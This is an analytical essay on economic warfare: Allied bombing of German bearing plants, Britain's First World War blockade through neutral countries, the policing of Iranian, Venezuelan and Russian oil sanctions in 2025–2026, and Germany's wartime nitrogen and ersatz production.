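The committee had asked most of the right questions. With evidence available by mid-1943, it could have answered several of them better:

- How big is the stock? American analysts in London were already cleaning captured German bearings and recording the markings, according to the CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting*. If the markings included dates, comparing them with the age of the machines would have given a rough idea of how long bearings sat in store.
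- How much of its use could the adversary give up? People in the trade tend to underestimate this. When air planners asked American railway experts how much capacity the United States could spare, they answered that any cut would be serious. Further study suggested that the country could lose almost a third without harming its war effort.
- Who else could supply the good? Since bombers could not attack Swedish and Swiss factories, the plan needed diplomats or rival buyers to close off that supply when the raids began.
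- How long would rebuilding take? The committee used British experience of German bombing to judge how well power stations would survive. It could have asked British manufacturers how their machine tools had fared too.
- Could the bombers return before the repairs were finished? On 13 June the Eighth Air Force had lost 22 of the 60 bombers that attacked Kiel, on the coast. On 28 July it lost 15 of the 39 that completed a mission to Oschersleben, deep inside Germany. It was therefore already doubtful that it could make a deep raid every few weeks.

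Doubt about whether the bombers could return was a strong reason to wait for escorts and then hit all the main bearing plants in quick succession. A raid that the attacker cannot soon repeat warns the adversary and gives it time to respond.

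## Closing routes through neutral countries, 1914–1918

In the First World War, Germany could buy almost everything it imported through neutral countries, much as it could still buy ball bearings from Sweden and Switzerland after the Schweinfurt raids of 1943. British sea power drove Germany's merchant fleet off the oceans within a week. Of about 1,500 ships, according to Broadberry and Vonyó, the Allies captured 245, 1,059 were trapped in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. But merchants in Switzerland and the "northern neutrals" (the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden) could buy American wheat or copper and send it on to Germany, a practice called transshipment.

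### What a navy could seize

The London Declaration of 1909 set out rules for naval war. The main naval powers signed it, but none ratified it. It allowed a navy to blockade an enemy's ports but not neutral ones. It also defined contraband, the goods a navy may take from a neutral ship because they would help the navy's enemy fight.

| Class | Examples | When a navy could seize it from a neutral ship |
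|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Arms, munitions, military equipment | Whenever it was bound for enemy territory, even by way of a neutral port |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, lubricants, clothing | Only if it was bound for the enemy's government or forces, and not on the way to a neutral port |
| Free list | Cotton, ores, fertiliser | Never |

The British could take rifles from a ship bound for Rotterdam if they could show that the rifles were going on to Germany. Lawyers called this principle "continuous voyage" because it treated the two legs of the trip as one. The British could not take wheat from the same ship, even if it was meant for the German army.

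On 20 August 1914 the British government announced that it would follow the Declaration with some changes, and extended the doctrine of continuous voyage to conditional contraband. Ministers justified this with reports that the German state had taken control of all food, so that any food for Germany was food for its government (Strøm 2019, *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*; Kruizinga 2005, *Neutrality in the balance*). The reports were false. In March 1915, after Germany had declared the waters around Britain a war zone, Britain claimed the right to stop all goods going to or from Germany. A cargo's contents then hardly mattered, but officials still had to work out where it was going.

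To close routes through neutral countries, British officials had to track cargoes, which was very hard. Before the war, naval planners had expected to track thousands of ships and had rejected tracking millions of cargoes as unworkable. The transatlantic telegraph could not carry all the details, so officials in North America sent many files by fast mail steamer, and these reached London only shortly before the cargoes reached Europe. The American government kept ships' cargo lists secret for 30 days after sailing, and the Scandinavian governments stopped publishing their trade figures.

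### How much got through

In the first year of the war, the value of goods shipped from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while shipments to Scandinavia rose by almost the same amount, from $20 million to $104 million. Some of the extra goods must have replaced what the Scandinavians could no longer buy from Russia and the rest of Europe, but Strøm considers the increase too large for that to explain all of it. The Netherlands received four times as much copper in one week of September 1914 as its industry normally used in a year.

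Britain itself supplied some of the goods that reached Germany through neutral countries. In the first six months of the war, the northern neutrals' share of British exports doubled, and their share of British re-exports (foreign goods sold on through Britain) trebled. These shares rose partly because Britain had lost its German and Belgian customers, but the quantities grew too. Allowing for inflation, Norway imported 50% more from Britain in 1915 than in 1913. The Admiralty complained that British metal was going to Danish canneries that packed meat for the German army.

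Exporters needed licences for this trade, but the committee that issued them assumed that exporters had checked their own customers. Eyre Crowe, who ran the Foreign Office's Contraband Department, noted that Britain was "freely giving licences to export to practically all neutral countries". The order of March 1915 made matters worse for a time because it covered so many more goods that licence applications nearly doubled. The head of the new licensing department dealt with the backlog by approving all the new applications. The Board of Trade, which wanted to protect British commerce, also let owners move 210 steamers off the British register in 1914. This gave neutral traders ships to carry the goods and cost Britain some of its control over those ships.

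Naval patrols brought 341 ships into Shetland and Orkney for inspection in the first three months of 1915, but officials ashore detained only 16. The Foreign Office did not want a quarrel with neutral governments, and it rarely had proof of where a cargo would end up.

### The Netherlands Oversea Trust

The Dutch government could not simply promise to stop imported goods from reaching Germany. A treaty guaranteed free traffic on the Rhine, and breaking it might give Germany a reason to invade. Germany had left the Netherlands out of its invasion plans partly because Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of its general staff, wanted a neutral "windpipe" through which to import supplies. But the British had stopped 52 Dutch ships by the end of August 1914, and the delays were hurting Dutch industry.

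Dutch businessmen got around this by making the promise privately. On 24 November 1914 they founded the Netherlands Oversea Trust, a company that acted as the official recipient of contraband goods from overseas. Importers had to pay the Trust a large deposit and sign a contract promising not to re-export the goods to Germany or its allies, as 1914-1918-online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014) explains. The Allies then let the goods through after a short inspection in a British port. Because the Trust was a private company, the Dutch government could say it had conceded nothing. Swiss and Danish businessmen set up similar arrangements.

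The Trust shifted much of the checking from British officials to people who knew the Dutch trade but had interests of their own. Its directors got the Allies to exempt some luxuries from the Dutch East Indies, which Dutch merchants sold in Germany at a great profit. The Trust's chairman also ran a company that shipped coffee and tobacco from the Indies. Kruizinga finds that the Trust did not at first reduce Dutch exports to Germany, partly because of such exemptions and partly because Dutch farmers could still sell their own produce there.

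### Quotas and home produce

Officials could seldom follow a cargo to its final buyer, so they began to compare a country's total imports with what it normally used. In November 1914 British warships seized four ships sailing from New York to Copenhagen with cargoes that were mostly food. The British suspected the food was meant for the German government or army, according to *British Prize Court Decision in the Chicago Packing House Cases* (1917), a summary in the *American Journal of International Law*.

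The judge in the prize court, which rules on captured ships and cargoes, compared the lard on these four ships with Denmark's pre-war imports, according to a newspaper report on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Denmark had imported about 1.4 million pounds of lard a year in the three years before the war. The four ships carried 19,252,000 pounds, more than thirteen years' supply, in under a month. The surplus could not have been replacing lost European supplies, because the pre-war figure covered imports from every country. Some of the meat and lard was in tins that met German army standards, and the court ruled against the owners.

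British officials also used quotas to limit neutral countries' imports. They estimated from pre-war figures how much of a good a country used at home, and tried to keep its imports to that amount. Britain first asked neutrals to accept these limits voluntarily. In February 1916 the government created a Ministry of Blockade under Lord Robert Cecil, who announced that Britain would decide for itself what was fair. He allowed the navy to delay ships that would not cooperate, which made refusal expensive, but he did not yet seize everything above the quota.

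But even a perfect check on re-exports would not have stopped a neutral country from selling Germany its own produce. If a country makes 100 tons of butter a year, its people might eat 60 and export 40. If it then imports 30 tons of margarine and its people eat that in place of butter, it can export 70 tons of butter. All the margarine stays in the country, as the importer promised, but Germany can buy 30 more tons of fat.

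Danish farmers fed their animals on American grain and fodder and sold much of the produce to Germany, which paid more than Britain. Between 1914 and 1915, Danish butter exports to Germany rose by about 21,500 tons, while those to Britain fell by almost as much, about 20,500 tons. Germany's share of all Danish exports rose from 30% before the war to 59% in 1916.

Cecil's ministry responded by trying to set quotas low enough that a neutral country could not sell food to Germany without running short itself. It also had to watch trade among the neutrals, since goods sent to Norway could free Norwegian produce for Sweden, which could in turn free Swedish produce for Germany. Kruizinga writes that Dutch exports to Germany gradually stopped under the quotas. Germany still took about 39% of Dutch exports in 1917, compared with 49% before the war, so this can be true only if total Dutch exports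 collapsed.

### Certificates, blacklists and coal

Cecil's ministry also made it easier for traders to comply and riskier not to. From March 1916 a shipper could have a cargo inspected before it left port and receive a certificate, known as a navicert, which guaranteed passage through the blockade. Ships without one attracted suspicion. The system could save shippers weeks of delay, and it gave British officials information they had struggled to collect themselves.

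Blacklists targeted companies instead of cargoes. From late 1915 the British government listed firms anywhere in the world that it believed were trading with the enemy. British subjects could not do business with listed firms, which also lost access to British banking and other services. A firm that broke its word over one cargo could lose much of its other trade, so officials no longer had to catch every shipment.

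Britain could put pressure on shipowners because their steamers relied on British coal, often taking it on at ports along the way. From October 1915, the owner of a neutral ship bound for Scandinavia had to guarantee that its cargo was not for the enemy. If the guarantee proved false, the British refused to supply the owner with more coal. Withholding coal from a whole country was less certain to work. Sweden could turn to Germany, which supplied about 7% of its imported coal in 1914 and nearly half in 1915.

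By the middle of 1916 few ships were avoiding inspection. Of 651 known to have passed through the northern entrances to the North Sea between late March and the end of June, patrols stopped 287, 330 called at British ports voluntarily or had navicerts, and 34 evaded the patrols. Scandinavian imports from the west had levelled off or begun to fall. But officials released many of the ships they stopped, because they had no firm quota agreements to enforce and the prize courts would not condemn a cargo without evidence.

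### The need for American goodwill

Britain could not treat neutral trade as ruthlessly as its admirals wanted, because much of that trade was American and Britain needed American supplies. Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, kept cotton off the early contraband lists to avoid offending the United States. He also promised American merchants that they could sell in Britain any cargoes the navy intercepted, so they risked little by trying to reach Germany.

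Britain's dependence on the United States grew as the war went on. In July 1916 the Ministry of Blockade blacklisted 87 American firms, and President Woodrow Wilson threatened to restrict Allied business in the United States. By that autumn, money raised in the United States covered about 40% of all British government spending, and the Board of Trade called the country an "absolutely irreplaceable source of supply". Britain kept the blacklist, but its dependence on American money and supplies prevented it from going much further.

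European neutrals had some leverage too. The best remaining route for western supplies to Russia ran through Sweden. From May 1915 the Swedish government let goods through to Russia only if the Allies allowed Sweden to import an equal quantity that it could re-export to Germany.

The American position changed after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. Neutral shipping fell sharply, and in April the United States entered the war. The neutrals had lost their most powerful defender, which now controlled many of the goods they wanted. The American government introduced its own blacklists, navicerts and coal controls and joined in rationing the neutrals' imports. Broadberry and Vonyó give these figures for American exports in the years to June 1916 and June 1918:

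| Destination | 1915–16, $ million | 1917–18, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 55.9 | 5.0 | −91% |
| Netherlands | 97.5 | 6.4 | −93% |
| Norway | 53.6 | 25.2 | −53% |
| Sweden | 52.0 | 4.1 | −92% |
| Switzerland | 8.0 | 21.2 | +165% |

The text names Norway twice, the second time apparently in place of Sweden. Switzerland did better because the French thought its economy was important to the Allies.

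Neutral countries still had some freedom to trade with Germany in 1918. The U.S. State Department's *The Taking Over of Dutch Ships* records that the United States took over Dutch ships in March 1918 and later offered the Netherlands coal if it would stop all food exports to Germany. The two governments reached an agreement on 25 November, two weeks after the armistice.

### Lambert's case for an immediate blockade

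The blockade took three years to reduce German imports by 61%. Nicholas Lambert (2012), in *Planning Armageddon*, argues that Britain had a much faster method available in 1914. In his account, the Admiralty had planned to use Britain's control of shipping, telegraph cables and finance to bring down the international trading system at once, and the government had approved the plan in 1912. After war broke out, ministers abandoned it for an improvised blockade, which business interests then weakened.

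Historians disagree about whether Britain had settled on any such plan. Kruizinga, writing before Lambert's book appeared, found that most prewar British planners thought a blockade of Germany would be either useless or politically dangerous. But the record of licences and reflagged ships strongly supports Lambert's claim that commercial interests weakened the blockade Britain did impose.

The claim that the original plan would have ended the war quickly is much harder to believe. Broadberry and Vonyó reply that the plan would have badly damaged Britain's own economy, when London was already in a financial crisis in August 1914, and alienated the neutrals, above all the United States. They add that the blockade later became much harsher but did not bring a quick victory, because Germany adapted. This second point is weaker, since a blockade that tightens over three years gives the adversary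 time to adapt that a sudden one might not. But Germany grew about four-fifths of its own food, so even cutting off all its imports immediately would probably have taken a long time to defeat it.

Britain could still have done better. From the first month of the war, it could have refused licences for its own exports and kept its ships on the British register, without interfering with any American cargo. British merchants would have lost some very profitable trade, and American goods would still have reached Germany through Copenhagen.

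## Policing concealed oil shipments from Iran, Venezuela and Russia

Unlike British officials in the First World War, who had to work out where neutral ships' cargoes were going, officials who enforce today's oil sanctions more often have to work out where a cargo came from. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil in 2018 and extended them to Venezuelan oil in 2019, and a Western coalition began restricting the trade in Russian oil in December 2022. All three exporters turned to the shadow fleet, tankers that carry sanctioned oil under concealed ownership, false flags or false positions. The shipbroker BRS estimated that 1,150 ships were carrying sanctioned oil worldwide in October 2025, according to S&P Global.

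### How the oil reaches its buyers

Most shadow tankers are old. A ship close to scrapping is cheap, so its owner loses little if a government seizes it. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, counts 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in October 2026, 93% of them more than 15 years old. The registered owner is often a shell company with no business besides the ship. If a government sanctions that company, the real owner can transfer the ship to another shell company.

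A ship also needs a flag, meaning registration in a country whose laws apply on board. Some owners move their tankers from one undemanding registry to the next, and others use the flag of a country that never registered the ship. KSE Institute found 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them had come from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had since switched to another flag, mostly Russia's.

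Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. A crew can switch off the transmitter, or send a false position so that the tanker seems far from the port where it is loading. In a ship-to-ship transfer, two tankers moor side by side at sea and the crews pump the oil across, so it reaches the refinery on a tanker that never visited the exporting country. Traders may also blend the oil with another crude and name a third country as its origin in the documents.

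Few cargoes need all of this. FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026) reports that the data firm Windward found 33 Russian cargoes that went through a ship-to-ship transfer in September 2026. They made up about 8% of the oil Russia shipped that month.

Analysts can often follow the ships anyway. Wickenden and Levi (2026), in *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, traced Russian crude that returned to Russia as petrol. The refinery at Vadinar, in western India, took all its crude from Russia in the first eight months of 2026. In August its operator, Nayara Energy, sold 120,000 tonnes of petrol made there to Rosneft, the Russian oil company that owns 49% of Nayara. Tankers carried the petrol to an anchorage off Damietta in Egypt, where crews pumped it into other ships bound for the Russian Arctic port of Beloe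 More. Every cargo travelled on a sanctioned tanker, and four of the six ships had flown a false flag within the past two years. Russia needed the petrol because Ukrainian drones had damaged its refineries.

Refining also gives the oil a new country of origin without false papers, much as Danish farmers once turned American fodder into butter for Germany. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that refineries using Russian crude in India, Turkey and Brunei sold €1.6 billion of fuel and other products to sanctioning countries that month. Some of these products were made from other countries' crude, because many of the refineries mix their supplies. In January 2026 the EU banned products made from Russian crude, but 12 shipments from such refineries still unloaded at its ports in October.

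### Stopping the oil or making it cheaper

The United States wanted Iran and Venezuela to export as little oil as possible, while the coalition against Russia wanted Russia to keep exporting oil but earn less from it. Russia exports so much that losing its oil would raise the world price, which would hurt the coalition's own voters and might leave Russia with more money from fewer barrels. A tanker of Iranian oil that reaches China is therefore a failure for the United States, but the coalition intended Russian oil to reach buyers such as India, provided the price was low enough.

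The coalition's main tool is the price cap. Coalition companies may ship, insure or finance Russian seaborne crude sold to other countries only if the price is at or below the cap. The cap began at $60 a barrel. The EU and Britain lowered it to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026. Refined products have separate caps.

In October 2026 Russia's average oil export price was $102.70 a barrel, $22.30 below the benchmark, according to KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026). The benchmark was therefore about $125. The table shows one way that buyers, shippers and traders might divide that $22.30 discount. The first and last figures follow from KSE Institute's data, and the three in between are assumptions.

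| Step | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|
| Benchmark price | 125.00 |
| Price cut for the refinery | −6.00 |
| Freight and insurance | −10.00 |
| Traders and other middlemen | −6.30 |
| Exporter receives | 102.70 |

The sanctions cost Russia less than the full $22.30, since any exporter pays some freight and some of the middlemen are Russian. If $4 of the freight is normal and a quarter of the remaining freight and middlemen's fees goes to Russian-owned firms, Russia loses about $15 a barrel. (Russian managers ran the ships for 26% of shadow fleet exports that month.)

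An exporter gains by evading the cap whenever the market price, after these deductions, is higher than the cap. In October 2026 an exporter could get roughly $103 by evading the cap or $44 by complying with it. In January 2026 Urals, Russia's main export grade, sold for about $40, so the cap made no difference. The cap is therefore hardest to enforce when oil is expensive, which is also when Russia earns most.

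Sellers can evade the price cap without using a shadow tanker. In August 2026, when Urals averaged $69.90, tankers owned or insured by coalition companies still carried 34% of Russia's crude, according to Wickenden and Levi. Some of those cargoes may have been exempt, but it is hard to see how most could have complied. Because the cap covers only the price of the oil, a seller can report a low price and recover the difference by overcharging for freight.

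Even strict enforcement would have limited reach. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October 2026. That is about the cut expected if prices were around $100 and the cap applied only to the 37% of the oil that travelled on coalition tankers. In February 2026 the EU planned to replace the cap with a ban on all maritime services for Russian crude (Lin 2026, S&P Global), but in July it froze the cap at $44.10 instead.

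### What happens to a sanctioned tanker

Governments have also sanctioned individual ships, more than 1,000 by July 2026. American listings have had the largest effect. KSE Institute (2026) found that only about 15% of the tankers on the American list kept loading in Russia between August and December 2025. Banks, ports and refineries outside the United States avoid these ships because dealing with them could mean losing access to the American financial system. British blacklists put the same kind of pressure on trading firms in 1916.

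*UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports a Foreign Office finding that tankers on Britain's sanctions list loaded 28% less oil in the year after they were listed. The Foreign Office also credits sanctions by Britain and its partners with forcing about 200 shadow tankers to stop trading or sit at anchor. These figures measure the harm to particular ships, and other tankers may have picked up the cargoes. Old tankers would also have lost some business without sanctions, so comparing the listed ships with similar unlisted ones would be more informative.

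Some of the idle ships returned to work. KSE Institute (2026) reports that sanctioned tankers' share of activity, measured in tanker-days, rose from 15% in July 2025 to 31% in April 2026. It also reports that early in 2026 Russia set up a company, Idas, to run ten listed tankers whose previous operators were also under sanctions. By October sanctioned shadow tankers were carrying 60% of Russia's seaborne oil. Their share rose partly because governments kept adding ships to the lists, but a listing probably also deters buyers less once most of the available ships have one.

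Placing ships under sanctions still raises shipping costs. In November 2025, a European shipbroker told S&P Global that owners of unsanctioned ships could charge 30% more to carry Russian oil.

Sanctions on the sellers had a clearer effect on the price. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Little-known trading firms soon took on some of the trade, and four of them handled 29% of Russia's crude exports that December. But China's large state-owned oil companies paused their purchases, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Oil Discounts to China Cost Billions Despite Price Surge* (2026), and from mid-December more than 150 million barrels of Russian crude were at sea at any time. gCaptain's *Russian Oil Most Discounted Since 2023 on Western Sanctions* (2026) reported that Urals sold for $30.62 less than the benchmark on 20 February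 2026, the widest gap since April 2023. Russia's oil export revenue that month was only $9.5 billion, according to KSE Institute (2026). The sanctions were only partly responsible, because low world prices and falling export volumes also reduced revenue.

### Flags and boardings

Under the law of the sea, a warship may not normally stop another country's merchant ship on the high seas. But it may board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, so flying a false flag exposes a ship to boarding. European governments began to use this power more often in 2026.

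On 14 June British marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, a Cameroon-flagged tanker, in the English Channel. By early December it was still anchored off Weymouth, carrying 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude. Schuler reports that the British government had no timetable for moving it and had not settled who would pay to unload the oil. The cargo equals less than four hours of Russia's seaborne exports. Boardings on this scale can matter only by deterring other owners and insurers. As of 11 November, the *Smyrtos* was the only tanker Britain had intercepted under its new boarding powers.

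On 1 December Spanish troops serving with the EU's naval force boarded the *Soufia 1* off Oman. The tanker was empty and had no valid flag. It was under sanctions for carrying Russian oil and had longstanding links with Iran, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Naval Force Boards Suspected Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Ship* (2026). gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reports that the force then let it go. A navy that may board a ship and check its papers does not, by that right alone, have the right to keep it. Britain and France scheduled talks in Paris for 4 December on whether to board more tankers.

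Shipowners have responded to the pressure on false flags. Wickenden counts 40 shadow tankers under false flags at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of the shadow fleet's Russian oil carried under the Russian flag rose from 6% to 47%. Wired-Gov's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026) attributes the shift partly to international pressure on other registries. A Russian flag makes a tanker easier to identify but removes the simplest legal ground for boarding it. A navy that stops the ship anyway risks a confrontation with Russia.

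The EU has also targeted businesses involved in these shipments. On 16 November it sanctioned 113 people and organisations, including ship managers and firms in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian oil products, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues* (2026). A trading firm is easier to replace than a tanker, so these sanctions probably cause delay and expense more than lasting loss.

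### Iran under blockade and Venezuela under supervision

American sanctions never stopped Iran from selling oil. Small independent refineries in China bought much of it at a discount. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US Navy later blockaded Iranian ports. gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026) reports that ship trackers found no tankers loading crude in Iran in September or October. At least 54 loaded tankers lay idle along the coast.

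Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day were still reaching the market through Iraq. He expected Iran's oil income to stop by the end of November but saw little chance of an early peace deal, because Iran was making demands that the White House could not accept. By early November, the blockade had constrained Iran far more than sanctions had, but it had not won a major concession.

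The war around the blockade has been expensive for other countries too. Attacks on shipping near the Strait of Hormuz continued through November, when Gulf oil exports were a little over 80% of their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026).

Venezuela now sells its oil openly again. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Washington then oversaw an agreement with global traders to sell the country's oil. MarineLink's *Venezuelan Oil Exports Remain Stable Despite Stagnant Production, High Freight Rates* (2026) reports that exports have returned to near their pre-sanctions level, and the United States is the largest buyer. October's exports were 21% higher than a year earlier, so Venezuela was still shipping about 900,000 barrels a day in late 2025. But sanctions may have contributed to the decay of its oil industry,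 whose ageing equipment now limits growth. Exports fell by 10% in November, according to Mendoza's *Venezuela Oil Exports Fall to 9-Month Low* (2026).

| Exporter | Aim of the sanctions | Exports in October 2026 | Ships | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Stop exports | No crude loaded onto tankers; some oil leaving through Iraq | At least 54 laden tankers idle in early November | Discounted before the war |
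| Venezuela | Stop exports, until January 2026 | 1.08 million barrels a day | 67 departures in the month | Sales under American supervision |
| Russia | Cut revenue | 6.8 million barrels a day, of which 5.4 million by sea | 285 tankers, including 184 shadow tankers | $22.30 below the benchmark |

### Counting the money

In the fourth year of the war in Ukraine, Russia exported 6% more crude than before the invasion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). But its oil revenue had fallen below the pre-invasion level. This was roughly what the price cap's designers wanted, so export volume alone is a poor measure of the campaign against Russian oil. In early 2026, before the attack on Iran, KSE Institute (2026) expected Russia's oil revenue to drop from $160 billion in 2025 to $115 billion in 2026.

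The war on Iran upset that forecast. Russian oil can reach China and India without passing through the Strait of Hormuz, so buyers wanted more of it when other supplies became scarce. China's state-owned companies resumed their purchases. The discount on Urals shrank from about 43% of the benchmark in February to 24% in August. Russian oil exporters earned almost $21.2 billion in October, about 65% more than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026).

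High prices also weakened governments' resolve to restrict Russian oil supplies. In May 2026 Britain temporarily allowed imports of diesel and jet fuel made from Russian crude. President Donald Trump announced a deal for Russia to supply more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and world markets, though none had reached an American port by the end of October. Trump called for calm in October while trying to lower fuel prices before the midterm elections, and Ukraine paused its attacks on Russian refineries for two weeks.

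Those attacks had cut Russia's exports of refined products, which sanctions had not done. In October these exports were about a third lower than a year earlier, while crude exports were about 4% higher. The government was also paying oil companies billions of roubles to keep supplying fuel to Russian drivers, so high export prices helped the budget less than the headline earnings suggest.

Sanctions still reduce Russia's income. At October's volume, the full discount of $22.30 a barrel comes to about $4.7 billion a month, and the more cautious figure of $15 to about $3.2 billion. Either sum is large for measures that leave the oil on the market. But Wickenden and Levi estimate that the Hormuz crisis added $35.9 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue in its first six months, more than a $22 discount would have cost Russia over the same period.

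## Foreseeing substitutes: nitrogen and ersatz goods in Germany, 1914–1918

A blockade can close every trade route and still fail if the adversary learns to make the good at home. Before the First World War, Germany relied on Chilean saltpetre, a natural sodium nitrate, for its explosives and much of its fertiliser. The Royal Navy ended the direct supply in December 1914, when it sank a German cruiser squadron off the Falkland Islands. German factories kept making explosives for almost four more years, largly with nitrogen from the air.

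### Why the loss of saltpetre was dangerous

Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, but its atoms are bonded in pairs so tightly that crops cannot use it. Plants need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrates. Explosives require it too. Factories make TNT by treating toluene, a liquid from coal tar, with concentrated nitric acid. Before 1914, manufacturers made nearly all their nitric acid from saltpetre.

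The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had seen the danger in 1903. He wrote that a power able to stop saltpetre leaving Chile's few harbours could make its opponent almost incapable of fighting. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, quotes this warning and gives a German newspaper's figures for the nitrogen that the country used in 1913:

| Source | Nitrogen, tons | Share |
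|---|---|---|
| Chilean saltpetre | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 4,500 | 2% |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 4,000 | 2% |

These numbers are approximate. Fehr (2009) found in *Die „Stickstofffrage“ in der deutschen Kriegswirtschaft des Ersten Weltkriegs* that some of the most-cited interwar figures on German nitrogen were wrong.

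In autumn 1914 the army was thought to need at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month. If all of that was TNT, it contained about 27,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Gasworks ammonia contained more than three times as much, so Germany already had enough fixed nitrogen for its shells if farmers gave some up. But it lacked the means to turn that much ammonia into nitric acid. Making a month's TNT took at least 10,000 tons of acid, and the first large German plant for making acid from ammonia, at Gerthe in the Ruhr, had produced only 1,495 tons in all of 1911.

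Stocks covered part of the gap. Retreating Belgian troops had left more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, enough for about 18,000 tons of TNT, or six weeks' supply. German companies had stocks of their own. The dye maker Hoechst was also producing 150 tons of nitric acid a day, nearly half of what the army's TNT would need, and was making an increasing share of it from ammonia. The army had to rely on these sources through the winter.

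### How to make nitric acid from air

The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen and hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. Low temperature also favours it because the reaction gives off heat, but a cold mixture reacts far too slowly to be useful. Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, compromised on 600°C and 200 times normal air pressure, where he calculated that about 8% of the mixture would be ammonia once the reaction had settled. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, would bring the mixture to that point quickly.

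Haber's assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built an apparatus that made this low yield acceptable. It cooled the gases until the ammonia turned liquid, drained it off, and recirculated the remaining gases with fresh nitrogen and hydrogen.

The chemical company BASF took up the process in 1909. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that the 100 grams BASF bought were probably most of the world's supply. After more than 2,000 tests, BASF's chemists found that iron with a small additive could replace it. Then the steel reactors burst, because hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the metal and made it brittle. Carl Bosch, who led the work, lined them with soft iron and had small holes made in the outer wall to let the hydrogen escape. On 9 September 1913 a new factory at Oppau, on the Rhine, began making 20 tons of ammonia a day.

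To make nitric acid, a factory mixes ammonia with air and passes it over another hot catalyst. The ammonia burns to nitric oxide, which reacts with more oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide. This reacts with water to form dilute nitric acid, which the factory then concentrates. The usual catalyst was platinum, which came from Russia. BASF found an alternative based on iron oxide in July 1914, just before the war cut off the platinum.

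The rival cyanamide process needed simpler equipment but far more electricity. Workers heated lime and coal in an electric furnace to make calcium carbide, then heated the carbide in pure nitrogen for about a day. This produced calcium cyanamide, a dark clinker that farmers could spread on their fields. A factory could also treat it with steam to release ammonia, then convert the ammonia into acid.

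### Building the plants

The German army had planned for a short war. After its advance on Paris failed in September 1914, the chemist Emil Fischer advised the government to greatly expand Haber-Bosch production. In October, Bosch guaranteed that an enlarged Oppau plant would supply the army from about March or April 1915. The state and BASF settled a contract in January that provided a subsidy of six million marks, and in March the Treasury also commissioned new cyanamide works. BASF began producing concentrated acid in May, only slightly later than Bosch had guaranteed.

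French aircraft bombed Oppau on 27 May 1915. The next big ammonia plant, at Leuna, was in central Germany, out of their reach and close to brown coal. Construction started on 19 May 1916, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left on 27 April 1917. By the end of the war, Leuna was making 400 tons a day and Oppau 250.

| Product | Around the start of the war | 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 20–30 tons a day | 650 tons a day |
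| Calcium cyanamide | About 30,000 tons a year | Nearly 600,000 tons a year |
| Nitric acid, Hoechst | 150 tons a day | 375 tons a day |
| Nitric acid, BASF | None from ammonia on this scale | 140 tons a day |

German munitions makers relied heavily on cyanamide for much of the war, although the Haber-Bosch process is better known. Fehr complains that historians have concentrated on BASF and neglected the other firms. An article on nitrate in 1914-1918-Online repeats the view that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run out of munitions and lost by 1915. However, the gasworks produced so much ammonia that the plants turning ammonia into acid were probably more critical at that stage than the ones making new ammonia.

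Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, writes that by the end of 1915 German industry was producing 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70% of what farmers wanted. The figure for farming looks high, given how short of fertiliser farmers were. By late 1918 the Haber-Bosch and cyanamide plants were fixing nitrogen at a rate of roughly 315,000 tons a year, well above Germany's entire consumption in 1913, but this came too late to help most of the wartime harvests.

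### Metals, oil and food

Germans called a replacement for a missing import *ersatz*, which means "substitute". Efforts to replace imported metals were among the successes. Before the war, officials had calculated that the Ruhr's stocks of imported materials, especially rubber and metals such as copper, would last three months. According to Kramer, Germany still had enough of these metals in 1918 to make munitions for at least another year. The state paid for new mines, which raised the output of nickel, tin and tungsten, and collected household objects made of copper, brass and bronze. A country that has imported copper for decades can reuse the copper in its household objects, but it can't reuse oil or food that people have already consumed.

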